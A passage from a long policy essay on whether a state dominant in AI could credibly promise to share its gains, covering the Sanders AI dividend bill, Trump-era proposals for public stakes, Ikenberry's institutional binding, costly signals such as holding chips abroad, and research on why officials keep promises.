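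The drafters anticipated that companies might try to avoid the tax. A company that later issued more shares would have to give the fund enough of them to keep the public's stake at half, so it could not dilute that stake as James I devalued his baronetcies by creating more of them. Moving its headquarters abroad would not normally let a company avoid the tax either.

The bill does much less to restrain Congress. According to its summary, it guarantees that AI's economic benefits will improve everyone's life, but under the U.S. Senate text, 5 per cent of the fund's average value is only "authorized to be appropriated" each year. In American budget law an authorisation provides no money. Congress would have to pass a separate appropriation, and it could choose a smaller amount or none. It could also spend the money on housing or health care instead of cheques, because the bill permits both.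 Alaska's dividend has depended on legislative appropriation since 2017, and the Sanders dividend would do so from the start.

The fund's capital would have weaker protection than Alaska's, because Congress would create the fund by ordinary law and could empty it the same way. A permanent appropriation would make the payout safer, but protecting the capital from a Congress determined to spend it would require a constitutional amendment.

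The bill would put seven commissioners in charge of the fund. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by Senate and House leaders. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Similar wording did not stop President Trump from dismissing members of several independent agencies in 2025, and the Supreme Court let a number of those dismissals take effect while the cases continued.

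These seven appointed commissioners would vote half the shares in America's largest AI companies, and that power could matter more than the cheques. On Levinson's argument, a say in decisions may outlast a fixed payment. But the commissioners would have that say, and the citizens who in principle own the fund could not elect or dismiss them.

Sanders told reporters that the payouts would come from company dividends, and he acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares. To pay out five per cent of $7 trillion, it would therefore need $350 billion in dividends. Since private shareholders would own the other half of the shares, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total, more than the roughly $630 billion that all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in 2024. Unless AI profits grow enormously, Congress would have to fund the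 $1,000 payments from other revenue or not make them.

The payout would also rise and fall with the market. The bill bases it on the fund's average value over one year, whereas Alaska averages over five. If AI shares halved in value and did not recover, the authorised payout would halve within about a year.

The bill is unlikely to pass soon. According to Munis (2026), in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, it had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 and would then have to be reintroduced. The Democrats' gains in November may make Congress more receptive to it, but President Trump could still veto it. Sanders also complained that AI companies can spend heavily against candidates who favour regulation, so the companies that would have to pay already have considerable power to oppose the bill.

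### A public stake by agreement

Trump prefers a voluntary arrangement. In 2025 he ordered officials to draft plans for a national wealth fund, and his administration has since taken holdings in Intel, US Steel and other companies, as Zuckerman recounts. In June 2026 he said AI companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the American public, and that he would soon meet them to discuss the idea. The companies had not heard about the meeting, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*.

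In July OpenAI discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares. *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) cited a person familiar with the talks who described them as very preliminary. OpenAI wanted other developers to contribute too, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining. Altman had told Sanders that he supported public ownership in principle but not a 50 per cent stake. Cameron's article showed that the fund was still only an idea by October.

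The payments would be modest. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) values a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion. A 5 per cent annual payout on that stake would give each American about $9 a year. Even this assumes there is money to pay out, and Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* quotes an observer who expects no normal dividends "for a very long time".

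Trump's advisers disagree about the form, which matters a great deal for a promise that has to last. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a wealth fund, according to Munis's summary of Semafor's reporting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rather put the shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025.

Of the American proposals, personal ownership comes closest to a completed transfer. With a fund, the government keeps the assets and decides each year what to pay. Shares in personal accounts would belong to the account holders, unlike Ephram Nestor's pension, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation if it takes private property. Congress could still tax the accounts heavily or restrict withdrawals, and Bessent's plan would leave out most adults.

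A government that owned shares in AI companies would also have a financial interest in their growth and in decisions about restricting their models, as both Axios articles point out. That might keep the payments going, since officials would want the companies to prosper, but it could also make the government slower to regulate them. Norway's fund mostly avoids this conflict because it invests only abroad, in thousands of companies that the Norwegian government does not control.

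### Claims from abroad

The Sanders bill declares that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and that its wealth must benefit humanity, but it directs the payments to the American people. OpenAI's public wealth fund is also for citizens, and Trump speaks of the American public. Of these plans, only the Windfall Clause was designed with the rest of the world in mind, and a foreigner could enforce it only if the contract gave someone the right to sue on the world's behalf.

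Norway's aid to Ukraine shows what other countries can expect when they have no such right. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, gas prices soared and Norway earned a vast windfall. Critics in several countries argued that Norway should pass the extra money on to Ukraine. Norway eventually pledged 85 billion kroner (about $8 billion) for 2025 and a similar sum for 2026. The contribution was generous, but Norway's parliament chose the amount and can choose a different one next year.

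A foreign government that wanted a firmer commitment could ask for shares in AI companies, registered in its own name. It would then no longer depend on a yearly vote in another country's legislature, though the leading state could still reduce the shares' value or take over the companies.

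## Institutions a dominant state builds to reassure others

A foreign government that held shares in the leading state's AI companies would depend on that state not to seize the shares. Strong states have sometimes tried to reassure others by founding international institutions and agreeing to follow the rules themselves. The political scientist John Ikenberry thinks a strong state can gain more this way than by using its power freely.

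### Why a winner might limit itself

*After Victory* (Ikenberry 2000) studies what states do after winning a major war, when they suddenly hold far more power than before. The winner can dominate the others, abandon them, or build an order that they accept. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment. If institutions make both less likely, those states have less reason to resist, and the winner spends less on forcing them to comply.

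The dominant state also expects its lead to shrink, so it gives up some gains now in return for rules that will still favour it once others catch up. Suppose a state that binds itself loses 2 units a year while it is dominant and gains 3 units a year afterwards. Over fifty years, binding itself leaves it better off if its dominance lasts less than thirty. A state that expected AI to keep it dominant for all fifty years would expect to lose 100 units and gain nothing.

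Ikenberry expects binding to work best when the gap in power is wide, because the winner can then afford concessions and the others are keener to get them. He also expects it to work better among democracies. Their decisions are more open, and foreign governments have more chances to influence them. He compares three settlements:

| Settlement | What the leading state wanted | Ikenberry's explanation of the result |
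|---|---|---|
| 1815 | Britain sought a general security guarantee among the great powers | It failed because most of them were not democracies and could not bind themselves. Russia's policy depended on the moods of its tsar |
| 1919 | President Wilson sought a League of Nations | A deal was within reach, but Wilson was stubborn, used American power poorly and faced allies with conflicting aims |
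| 1945 | The United States built the United Nations, NATO, the Bretton Woods economic institutions and alliances in Asia | It lasted because the gap in power was very wide and the main members were democracies |

Three cases can't show which factor mattered most, especially since the settlement that lasted was also the one with a common enemy, the Soviet Union. Ikenberry accepts that the Cold War makes the effect of institutions hard to measure, so he treats the years after it as a better test. NATO survived, and America's allies did not combine against the United States. He also argues that the Soviet Union let a united Germany join NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less threatening. But the Soviet economy was failing by then, and Moscow had little power to refuse.

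### The realist reply

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the power and interests of states, doubt that institutions reassured America's allies. The political scientist Randall Schweller reviewed Ikenberry's book in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, and Jervis, Nau and Schweller continued the argument in a 2002 exchange of letters, *Institutionalized Disagreement*. Schweller argued that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". A strong state can use an institution it controls to bind others, but an institution it doesn't control is too weak to bind it. In his view, the allies stayed because they trusted American intentions.

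His view has plenty of support in American history. The American Prospect lists occasions when the United States ignored its partners or the UN, including its abrupt exit from the Bretton Woods currency system in the early 1970s, the invasions of Grenada and Panama, and the bombing of Kosovo. Ikenberry himself writes that after 1945 Washington tried to bind other states while keeping itself as free as possible.

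Robert Jervis thought institutions matter because they shape what a government wants and is able to do before it faces a decision. He conceded that they rarely stop a great power at the moment of decision itself. NATO met many of West Germany's needs for security and status, which helps explain why Germany has no nuclear weapons today. An institution might similarly affect which AI weapons a leading state builds, years before anyone is tempted to use them.

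Schweller replied that this is very hard to disprove, and proposed a test. If Jervis is right, states should depart from the rules less often over time, even when the leading power is in decline. If they depart more often, institutions probably had little force of their own.

### How the United States has treated its allies since 2025

By Schweller's test, recent American conduct supports the realists' view. Foreign Affairs' *America the Predatory Hegemon* (2026) lists tariffs, threats of territorial conquest and military intervention among President Trump's methods, directed at friends as well as enemies. Walt's *The Predatory Hegemon* (2026) describes the aim as extracting "concessions, tribute, and displays of deference" from both. The treaty withdrawals fit the same pattern, as does an older dispute at the World Trade Organization, whose appeals body has been unable to hear cases since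 2019 because American presidents of both parties blocked new judges.

In the dispute over Greenland, Washington still faced some restraint, probably more from Europe's economic weight than from NATO. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire the island, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. He dropped the threat within days, after European governments had discussed retaliation and share prices had fallen. NATO's secretary general helped arrange the retreat, so the alliance was of some use as a place to negotiate, but its rules had not prevented the threat.

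These events don't fully support the realists either. If fear of Moscow held the order together, it is hard to explain why the order outlasted the Soviet Union by more than thirty years. Schweller's own explanation, American good intentions, fits the events better, but weaker states can take little comfort from it because an election can change those intentions.

Ikenberry's claim about why weaker states cooperate has held up better than his claim that institutions restrain the strong. Governments that no longer trust American restraint have begun to reduce their dependence on it. Crebo-Rediker, in *The Broken Economic Order*, expects this to last beyond the current administration and notes that Europe is questioning its reliance on American security. Walt thinks predation will fail in the long run because a world with several great powers gives other states alternatives. But CISAC's *Don't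 Give Up on Global Order* argues that the United States can restore the order, though it reports a growing consensus that the order is dead.

Ikenberry argues that a leading state binds itself because others will eventually catch up, and Walt argues that a predatory one fails because others can turn elsewhere. Both pressures would be weaker on a state with overwhelming AI power, so it would gain less from restraint and lose less from predation.

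### Four ways to signal restraint

Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do beforehand to convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They use a standard classification of *costly signals*, which are acts whose cost is meant to make a promise more believable. Its four categories differ in when the state bears the cost and whether the state's later conduct affects it.

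| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops in a crisis |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base in an ally's country |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some or all of the money by keeping its word | A deposit that it forfeits if it attacks |

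Sunk and instalment costs reveal little about whether a government is peaceful, because an aggressive one has more reason to accept them. Suppose a rival's preventive attack would do the leading state 30 units of harm, and an aggressive government would gain 50 by dominating the rival later. A peaceful government would accept costs of up to 30 to prevent the attack. An aggressive one would accept up to 80, because preventing the attack also preserves its chance to dominate, so the rival can't infer peaceful intentions from any cost that a peaceful government would accept.

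Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they change what the government will want to do later. If dominating the rival would trigger a loss of more than 50, even an aggressive government would hold back, so the rival would not need to know whether the government was aggressive. But if the loss is smaller, an aggressive government can make the same promise, wait until it is strong, and then accept the penalty.

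Embarrassment is unlikely to stop a dominant state from breaking its promises. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state might not care what other governments thought. It would still have some reason to keep its word, since it might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a hostile one, but Patell and Guest consider this reason too weak on its own.

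### Congress and secret weapons

Some of Patell and Guest's proposals would make it harder for a president to attack without warning Congress. Under current law, the president must report the use of force within 48 hours and normally end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. Presidents have found ways around this. Government lawyers argued that the 2011 air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" and that the 2018 strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense.

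Patell and Guest suggest requiring consultation with Congress before any *first strike*, which they define as an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The requirement would need careful wording to cover attacks run by AI. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and finish in an afternoon.

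Patell and Guest also want to close gaps in the rules on covert action. A president can limit advance notice to eight leading members of Congress, or give none and report afterwards "in a timely fashion". Congress could replace that phrase with a fixed deadline. The most secret weapons programmes can have "waived" status, which lets the defence secretary brief only a few people on each relevant committee. Patell and Guest would bar this status for weapons derived from AI.

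Such laws would help most if Congress were willing to use them, but it has often been reluctant to defend even its control of spending. Congress has enacted none of the earlier war powers bills that Patell and Guest discuss. New rules for AI weapons might also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were nearly ready.

More seriously, AI could weaken Congress itself. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an AI system able to defeat other great powers would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to survive. If those checks failed, the advantage Ikenberry attributes to democracies would disappear when other countries most needed it.

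### Holding computing power abroad

Patell and Guest also consider *escrow*, in which an independent third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its promise. They see three difficulties:

- **When to return it.** A government could wait for its deposit to come back and then attack. Computing power offers a way round this. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it behaved. If it broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them.
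- **How much to deposit.** A sum large enough to deter an aggressive government may be politically impossible, and because of the power shift problem it may not deter for long. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historic artefacts.
- **How to stop theft.** A state strong enough to dominate its rivals might also take the deposit back by force. The host could destroy the chips as soon as it detected an attack, so the attacker would have to strike both targets at once.

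Chips would also need constant replacement. Suppose a fifth of American computing power sat abroad and the national total then doubled every year. If nobody added to the foreign stock, its share would fall to about 0.6 per cent after five years. The United States would have to keep sending new chips while it was gaining the strength to stop.

They also suggest a penalty that takes effect automatically, such as cutting power to military data centres when sensors detect a first strike. They compare it to the "snapback" clause of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025 and the UN restored the sanctions, though Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. In that case, stronger states were punishing a weaker one, whereas a dominant state could refuse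 to install the cut-off switch in its next generation of data centres.

### Can any promise outweigh survival?

Katzke and Futerman assume that states put their survival first. They argue that if one state's AI project could leave the others defenceless, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Patell and Guest quote Hendrycks and Khoja's blunter claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". On this view, the penalty for breaking a promise hardly matters, because a state that has lost its independence gains nothing from it.

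Patell and Guest's model shows how hard it is to reassure a rival. Let *c* be what the rival would lose by launching a preventive attack, *V* what it would lose if the leader turned on it, and *p* the chance that a peaceful leader becomes aggressive. If the leader is certain to become dominant, the rival refrains from attacking only when *p* is at most *c*/*V*. If the rival thinks the leader will become dominant only with probability *q*, the limit rises to *c*/(*qV*).

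| What the rival would lose (*V*), if an attack costs it 30 | Highest acceptable *p* if dominance is certain | Highest acceptable *p* if dominance is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 1% | 5% |

Restraint is therefore much easier to make credible when dominance is uncertain, as Patell and Guest also conclude. Even when dominance is certain, they think several measures combined with technical breakthroughs might make it credible.

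The survival objection is strongest against the hope that institutions could reassure a rival completely. But a preventive attack could also end in nuclear war, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge, so the rival must weigh one threat to its survival against another. A modest increase in trust might be enough to make it wait. Katzke and Futerman would prefer states to agree not to build superintelligence and to verify compliance, so that none would have to trust a dominant power.

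### A promise to pay is a smaller promise

Most recipients would survive a missed payment, so the survival objection doesn't apply to a promise to share the AI gains. A country might reasonably accept a 30 per cent risk of losing a dividend, but never the same risk of conquest. It would also notice a missed payment straight away and could withdraw its cooperation, whereas a successful first strike might leave it unable to respond.

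The penalty can be smaller too. To secure $5 billion a year indefinitely, a deposit would need to be worth about $100 billion at 5 per cent interest. That is expensive, but it can be calculated, whereas nobody can put a comparable price on world domination. If the deposit consisted of chips, the leading state could keep using them, so it would give up less than if it handed over $100 billion in cash.

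The argument about imitation applies fully to promises to share the gains from AI. A government that plans to stop paying will accept any initial expense smaller than what it expects to gain, so recipients should ask what it would forfeit by stopping. The leading state also has less reason to offer a forfeitable deposit to recipients that pose no military threat to it.

Payment also depends on the leading state's restraint. A state that can threaten another's survival can demand its money back or seize the chips in its territory, so a promise to pay would not be enough to protect the recipient.

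## Obeying the law from conviction or from calculation

A state that nobody can threaten will obey the law only if its leaders believe they should. How much a weaker party could rely on that belief depends on why officials obey the law now. Some scholars think officials treat a legal rule as a reason in itself to obey, while others think officials obey because breaking the rule would harm their interests.

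### Treating the law as a reason

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the first attitude the *internal point of view*. Someone watching traffic from outside may learn that drivers usually stop at red lights and that police fine those who don't. A driver who accepts the rule treats a red light as a reason to stop and a ground for criticising anyone who drives on. Hart thought a legal system could exist even if many citizens obeyed only from fear, but not unless its officials accepted its basic rules in this way.

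For Hart, officials can accept the rules without thinking them morally right. They might do so from habit, from a wish to do as others do, or because it serves their long-term interests. Officials who accept a rule out of self-interest would have no reason to keep accepting it once it stopped serving them, so the internal point of view protects a promise only when it rests on more than self-interest.

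The psychologist Tom Tyler looked for such a motive among ordinary people. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts were legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, while the perceived risk of punishment made much less difference. But the offences were mostly minor, such as speeding and littering, and respondents reported their own behaviour.

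Chafetz, in *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, applies a similar idea to constitutions. He thinks that Levinson's list of mechanisms leaves out political morality, and that people may feel obliged to let the community decide what the public good requires. Such a sense of obligation would give officials a reason to pay a dividend their own people had voted for, but less reason to pay foreigners, who don't belong to the community that decides.

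### Obeying because a breach would hurt

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think American presidents obey the law from calculation. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they attack the belief that law "does and should constrain the executive" (quoted in The American Conservative). Samples points out in *After The Rule Of Law* that they don't think presidents are unbound. They think elections and public opinion impose most of the limits that lawyers credit to the law. In *Presidential Power, Historical Practice, and Legal Constraint* (2016), Bradley and Morrison note growing doubts about whether political checks work reliably either.

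Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner made a parallel argument about treaties in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They argued that states often comply because the law happens to match what they already wanted, which they called a *coincidence of interest*. Many countries that have renounced landmines, for example, had no use for them. In other cases a stronger state forces compliance, or a state complies because it wants others to cooperate later.

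Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, go further and try to explain law without assuming that anyone feels bound by it. Their model has one seller and two buyers. If the seller gains 5 by cheating a buyer and loses 3 for each buyer who then stays away, only a joint boycott deters it. The buyers disagree about what counts as cheating, as the two groups do in Weingast's game with a ruler, so they need an institution to settle it. Each buyer must be able to predict the institution's rulings and expect the other buyer to act on them. The institution therefore has to be public, clear, stable and impartial, the qualities people admire in law.

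Hadfield and Weingast say in a footnote that the rules need to serve only those whose help makes the punishment work. If the seller became so rich that it lost only 1 from a joint boycott, no buyer's help would matter, and the model would predict no legal order.

### The same missing enforcer

Lawyers often regard constitutional law as solid and international law as doubtful, because no world government exists to enforce treaties. Goldsmith and Levinson (2009) reply in *Law for States* that no authority above the state enforces its constitution either. James Madison, a main drafter of the US Constitution, dismissed bills of rights as "parchment barriers". His contemporary Roger Sherman said that no bill of rights had bound a government for longer than a honeymoon unless the rulers wanted to preserve the rights.

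Goldsmith and Posner's coincidence of interest also occurs in constitutional law. Goldsmith and Levinson write that many constitutional rules "lock doors that powerful political actors do not much care about opening". The US Supreme Court has rarely opposed a determined national majority, and when it resisted Roosevelt's New Deal, the backlash nearly destroyed it.

A promise to citizens is therefore safer than a promise to foreigners only if citizens can do more to hurt the government or officials feel more strongly bound to them. Putting the promise in a constitution does not make it safer by itself.

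### What would tell the two apart

Goldsmith and Levinson also mention rules that powerful groups obey against their immediate interests. Populous American states accept having no more senators than small ones, and popular presidents leave after two terms. These examples look like conviction, but a calculating politician might obey too, because defiance could start a ruinous fight. Only some situations separate the two accounts:

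| Situation | Officials with conviction | Calculating officials |
|---|---|---|
| A breach would cost more than it gained | Obey | Obey |
| A breach would pay, and nobody could punish it | Obey | Breach |
| An existing punishment lapses | Go on obeying | Start to breach |

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer set a stricter test by looking for officials who obeyed laws they thought wrong, since an official who obeys a law she agrees with may simply be doing what she thinks best. In *When and How (If at All) Does Law Constrain Official Action?* (2010), he hypothesizes that officials rarely obey such laws just because they are the law. He also suspects that voters rarely punish illegal acts whose results they like. If so, a government might lose few votes by cancelling payments abroad, even if everyone agreed that doing so was illegal.

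His test may be too strict for promises. *How to Explain Things with Force* (2016) criticises his assumption that moral reasons exist independently of the law. A promise creates a new moral reason, so an official who pays because "we gave our word" is keeping the promise for the right kind of reason, even if she has no special respect for law.

Real cases seldom clearly pass either test. In March 2004, Justice Department lawyers, including Goldsmith, concluded that part of President George W. Bush's secret surveillance programme was unlawful. Bush renewed it anyway, then changed it after several senior officials prepared to resign. The officials were ready to give up their jobs over an illegality the public knew nothing about, which suggests conviction. But Bush faced mass resignations in an election year, so calculation is enough to explain why he changed the programme.

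### Diplomats who couldn't be fined

New York's parking rules provide an unusually clean test of whether officials obey the law from conviction or from calculation. Until late 2002, immunity let diplomats at the United Nations ignore parking fines. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007) that diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid in about five years. Those from countries with a reputation for corruption had far more unpaid tickets than others, while those from Norway, Sweden, Japan and Canada had none. The city then gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic number plates, and violations fell by almost 98 per cent.

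Both accounts are right about some officials, since some obeyed when nobody could fine them and many others obeyed only once the city could punish them. Diplomats from countries where people disliked the United States also broke the rules more often, which is a bad sign for promises to unpopular foreigners. This evidence is limited, though, because embassies could still discipline their own staff, and a convenient parking space is a much smaller temptation than a share of the gains from AI.

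### Keeping promises to strangers

Laboratory experiments can remove punishment more completely. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg paired anonymous players. The first player could settle for $5 each or let the second choose. The second could then take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first $12 five times out of six. A first player who received nothing couldn't tell whether the second had taken the $14 or rolled the die and lost.

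Without communication, 44 per cent of second players chose to roll. When they could first send a message, which often contained a promise, 67 per cent did. Many people gave up $4 to keep their word to a stranger who would never know if they broke it.

In a later experiment by Christoph Vanberg, *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), players exchanged promises, and a computer then secretly gave some of them new partners, who had received similar promises from someone else. About 73 per cent of players who had made a promise kept it when they stayed with their original partner, but only about 54 per cent of those given a new partner did what that partner had been promised. The partners' expectations were the same in both cases, so people seem to feel bound by their own promises more than by other people's expectations. This bears directly on changes of government, because a new government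 inherits promises that somebody else made.

People are also more likely to lie when they gain more from it. In Uri Gneezy's *Deception* (2005), 17 per cent of participants lied when a lie gained them $1 and cost a stranger $10. When they stood to gain $10 at the same cost to the stranger, 52 per cent lied. Nobody can run this experiment with trillions of dollars, but the trend suggests that larger gains may tempt more people to lie.

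### Does more power make people take more?

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. In the *dictator game*, the other player can't refuse. Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues' 2004 analysis of many ultimatum experiments found an average offer of about 40 per cent. In Christoph Engel's 2011 analysis of dictator experiments, people gave about 28 per cent on average, and 36 per cent gave nothing. Taking away the recipient's veto therefore reduced the average share by about a third without eliminating it.

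In most of these games, the experimenter simply gives the dictator the money. In *Hardnose the Dictator* (2002), Todd Cherry and colleagues made dictators earn it by answering test questions and kept their choices secret even from the experimenters. About 95 per cent of these dictators gave nothing. A leading state would probably believe that it, too, had earned its gains from AI.

Michel Handgraaf and colleagues report a more hopeful result in *Less Power or Powerless?* (2008). They varied how much a recipient could hurt the proposer by refusing an offer. Offers fell as this threat weakened, but rose again when the recipient had no power at all. The researchers attribute the rise to a sense of responsibility towards someone helpless. A weaker party might therefore do worst when it has only a little leverage, because the stronger side still treats it as an opponent.

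Samuel Bendahan and colleagues examined power over several people at once in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015). In an experiment with 478 participants, leaders divided money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with three followers took more at the group's expense than leaders with one, and leaders with more options took more than those with fewer. A second experiment followed 240 participants over repeated decisions. Honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

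All these participants played for small sums and expected to return to ordinary life afterwards. They also received their power by chance, whereas political leaders compete for it.

### What Britain paid to suppress the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the leading example of costly moral action by a whole state. Britain banned its own trade in 1807, when its ships carried about half of the enslaved people crossing the Atlantic, and spent the next sixty years pressing other countries to stop theirs. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that the campaign cost Britain an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year and that about 5,000 Britons died in it, mostly from disease. It also led to a short undeclared war with Brazil and damaged relations with France and the United States. The people who benefited most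 were Africans who could not have punished Britain for doing nothing.

The headline figure of 1.78 per cent of national income is uncertain. Naval patrols, courts and diplomacy came to only 0.05 per cent, and compensation to slave owners to 0.09. Most of the rest is trade that Britain would supposedly have kept, which nobody can measure exactly. The listed items also add up to 1.95 per cent, which doesn't match the headline figure.

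Historians also disagree about Britain's motives. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, stresses prestige and strategy, including a wish to deny the Americans moral credit for acting first. But prestige can hardly explain sixty years of expense. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan on parliamentary votes over whether to end the patrols, which used over 14 per cent of the fleet at their peak. They found that ideology explained support for the patrols better than any other factor.

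Electoral calculation also mattered. Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England, formed the core of the movement and made up about 21 per cent of voters after 1832. The gap between the two main parties was usually smaller than that, so Kaufmann and Pape conclude that governments found it safest to give the abolitionists what they wanted. In 1841 a government proposed cutting duties on foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves, and fell after 33 of its own MPs deserted it.

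The abolitionists lost when enough other voters wanted something different. Unequal sugar duties had been costing consumers over £5 million a year, and in 1846 Parliament agreed to equalise them. Demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba then rose. Parliament had also paid £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people it freed, largely because its wealthy members would not set a precedent against private property.

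The campaign shows that a state can make a large sacrifice for foreigners who have no power over it. But the convictions were mainly those of voters, and ministers acted partly because those voters could remove them from office. A government that no longer feared its voters would need to hold such convictions itself to do the same.

### From individuals to governments

Findings about individuals carry over to governments only in part. Groups tend to behave more selfishly than individuals in experiments, according to a 2012 review by Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter. A minister also spends other people's money. She might be ashamed to cheat a stranger herself, yet may feel that her duty to her own citizens requires her to stop paying foreigners, so conviction can lead her to break a promise as well as to keep it.

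Governments give some money to people who can't demand it. Kaufmann and Pape report that rich countries' development aid averaged 0.33 per cent of national income from 1975 to 1996, and that Norway, the most generous, gave 1 per cent. These amounts are a fairer guide to how generous governments usually are than the campaign against the slave trade, which Kaufmann and Pape chose because it was the most expensive case they could find.

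On the other hand, a few people with strong convictions can sometimes restrain the rest of a government, as the lawyers did in 2004. They could do so because Bush needed them. Law-following AI might do the same, but only if the ruler could not retrain it.

### A government that knows it will never face punishment

In Plato's *Republic*, a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon, one of the speakers, argues that anyone with such a ring would behave just as badly. A government with enough AI power could be in the shepherd's position without needing to hide. It may have promised other countries a fifth of its AI revenue, but it would know that no voter, court, soldier or foreign state could ever make it pay.

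The leaders who made the promise may well keep it. They may not be typical, though, because competition for power can favour people who break promises. If 80 per cent of would-be leaders would keep their word, but each of the others were three times as likely to win, only 57 per cent of winners would keep theirs.

Payments made from conviction also depend on whether later leaders share it. If each new leadership has a 90 per cent chance of sharing its predecessor's conviction, and payments stop for good the first time one doesn't, they have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten changes of leadership. If payments can instead resume, and each leadership without conviction has a 30 per cent chance of being followed by one that has it, payments will be made about three quarters of the time in the long run. But a ruler who can't be punished can't be voted out either, and may choose successors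 who think as he does.

Even sincere leaders can persuade themselves that they owe less. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues, 26 per cent of the players who set the payouts chose $6 for themselves and $1 for the other player over $5 each. In another version, the players choosing the payouts didn't know whether taking the $6 would hurt the other player, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Many didn't click, and where it did hurt the other player, 63 per cent took the $6. A government could likewise avoid asking what the recipients needed, or decide that the promise really meant investing their share "on their behalf", and no court or opposition would be able to correct it.

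It is also unclear whether people would keep learning to respect promises. The legal scholar Harold Koh, as summarised by Goldsmith and Levinson, argues that states come to obey international law as their own institutions absorb it into domestic law. Officials learn the habit of obeying it in law schools, courts and ministries, which exist because somebody needs them. If AI did the work of these institutions and no ruling could bind the government, the training might become a mere formality.

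Norms can outlast the institutions that created them, at least for a few generations. Sascha Becker and colleagues, in *The Empire Is Dead, Long Live the Empire!* (2016), compared people on either side of the old Habsburg border within modern countries such as Poland and Romania. Those on the formerly Habsburg side still trusted courts and police more and paid fewer bribes, nearly a century after the empire fell. But the states that replaced it also had courts and police that people needed, so the norm stayed useful.

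### Why conviction might hold, and why it might not

An optimist could argue that governments have broken their promises in emergencies that a government with overwhelming AI power would not face. The Stuart kings needed money for wars, Roosevelt faced a depression and Chad's president was fighting rebels. If AI also made the government vastly rich, it could keep the promise and hardly notice the expense, so even a weak conviction might be enough. The recipients' helplessness might give leaders a sense of responsibility, as in Handgraaf's experiment. Leaders who cared about the promise could also choose and educate successors who cared too, without fear that a less scrupulous rival would overtake them.

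The pessimist replies that a share defined as a percentage never becomes cheap, because a fifth of AI revenue is still a fifth however large the revenue grows. Leaders can always find another use for the money, such as prestige, further research or benefits for their own people. Almost all the evidence for conviction also comes from people who grew up where breaking promises usually had consequences. It can't show how leaders would behave after decades without consequences, or how successors who had never known any would behave. The optimist needs conviction to survive every change of leadership, because a single leader who lacks it may be able to end the sharing permanently.

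The pessimist has the better case over the long run, but not necessarily over the first few years. A weaker party could reasonably put some trust in the leaders who made the promise, especially if the promise was clear and its cost was capped. It should put much less trust in payments due several leaderships later, and it has good reason to ask for as much as possible while the leaders who made the promise are still in office.
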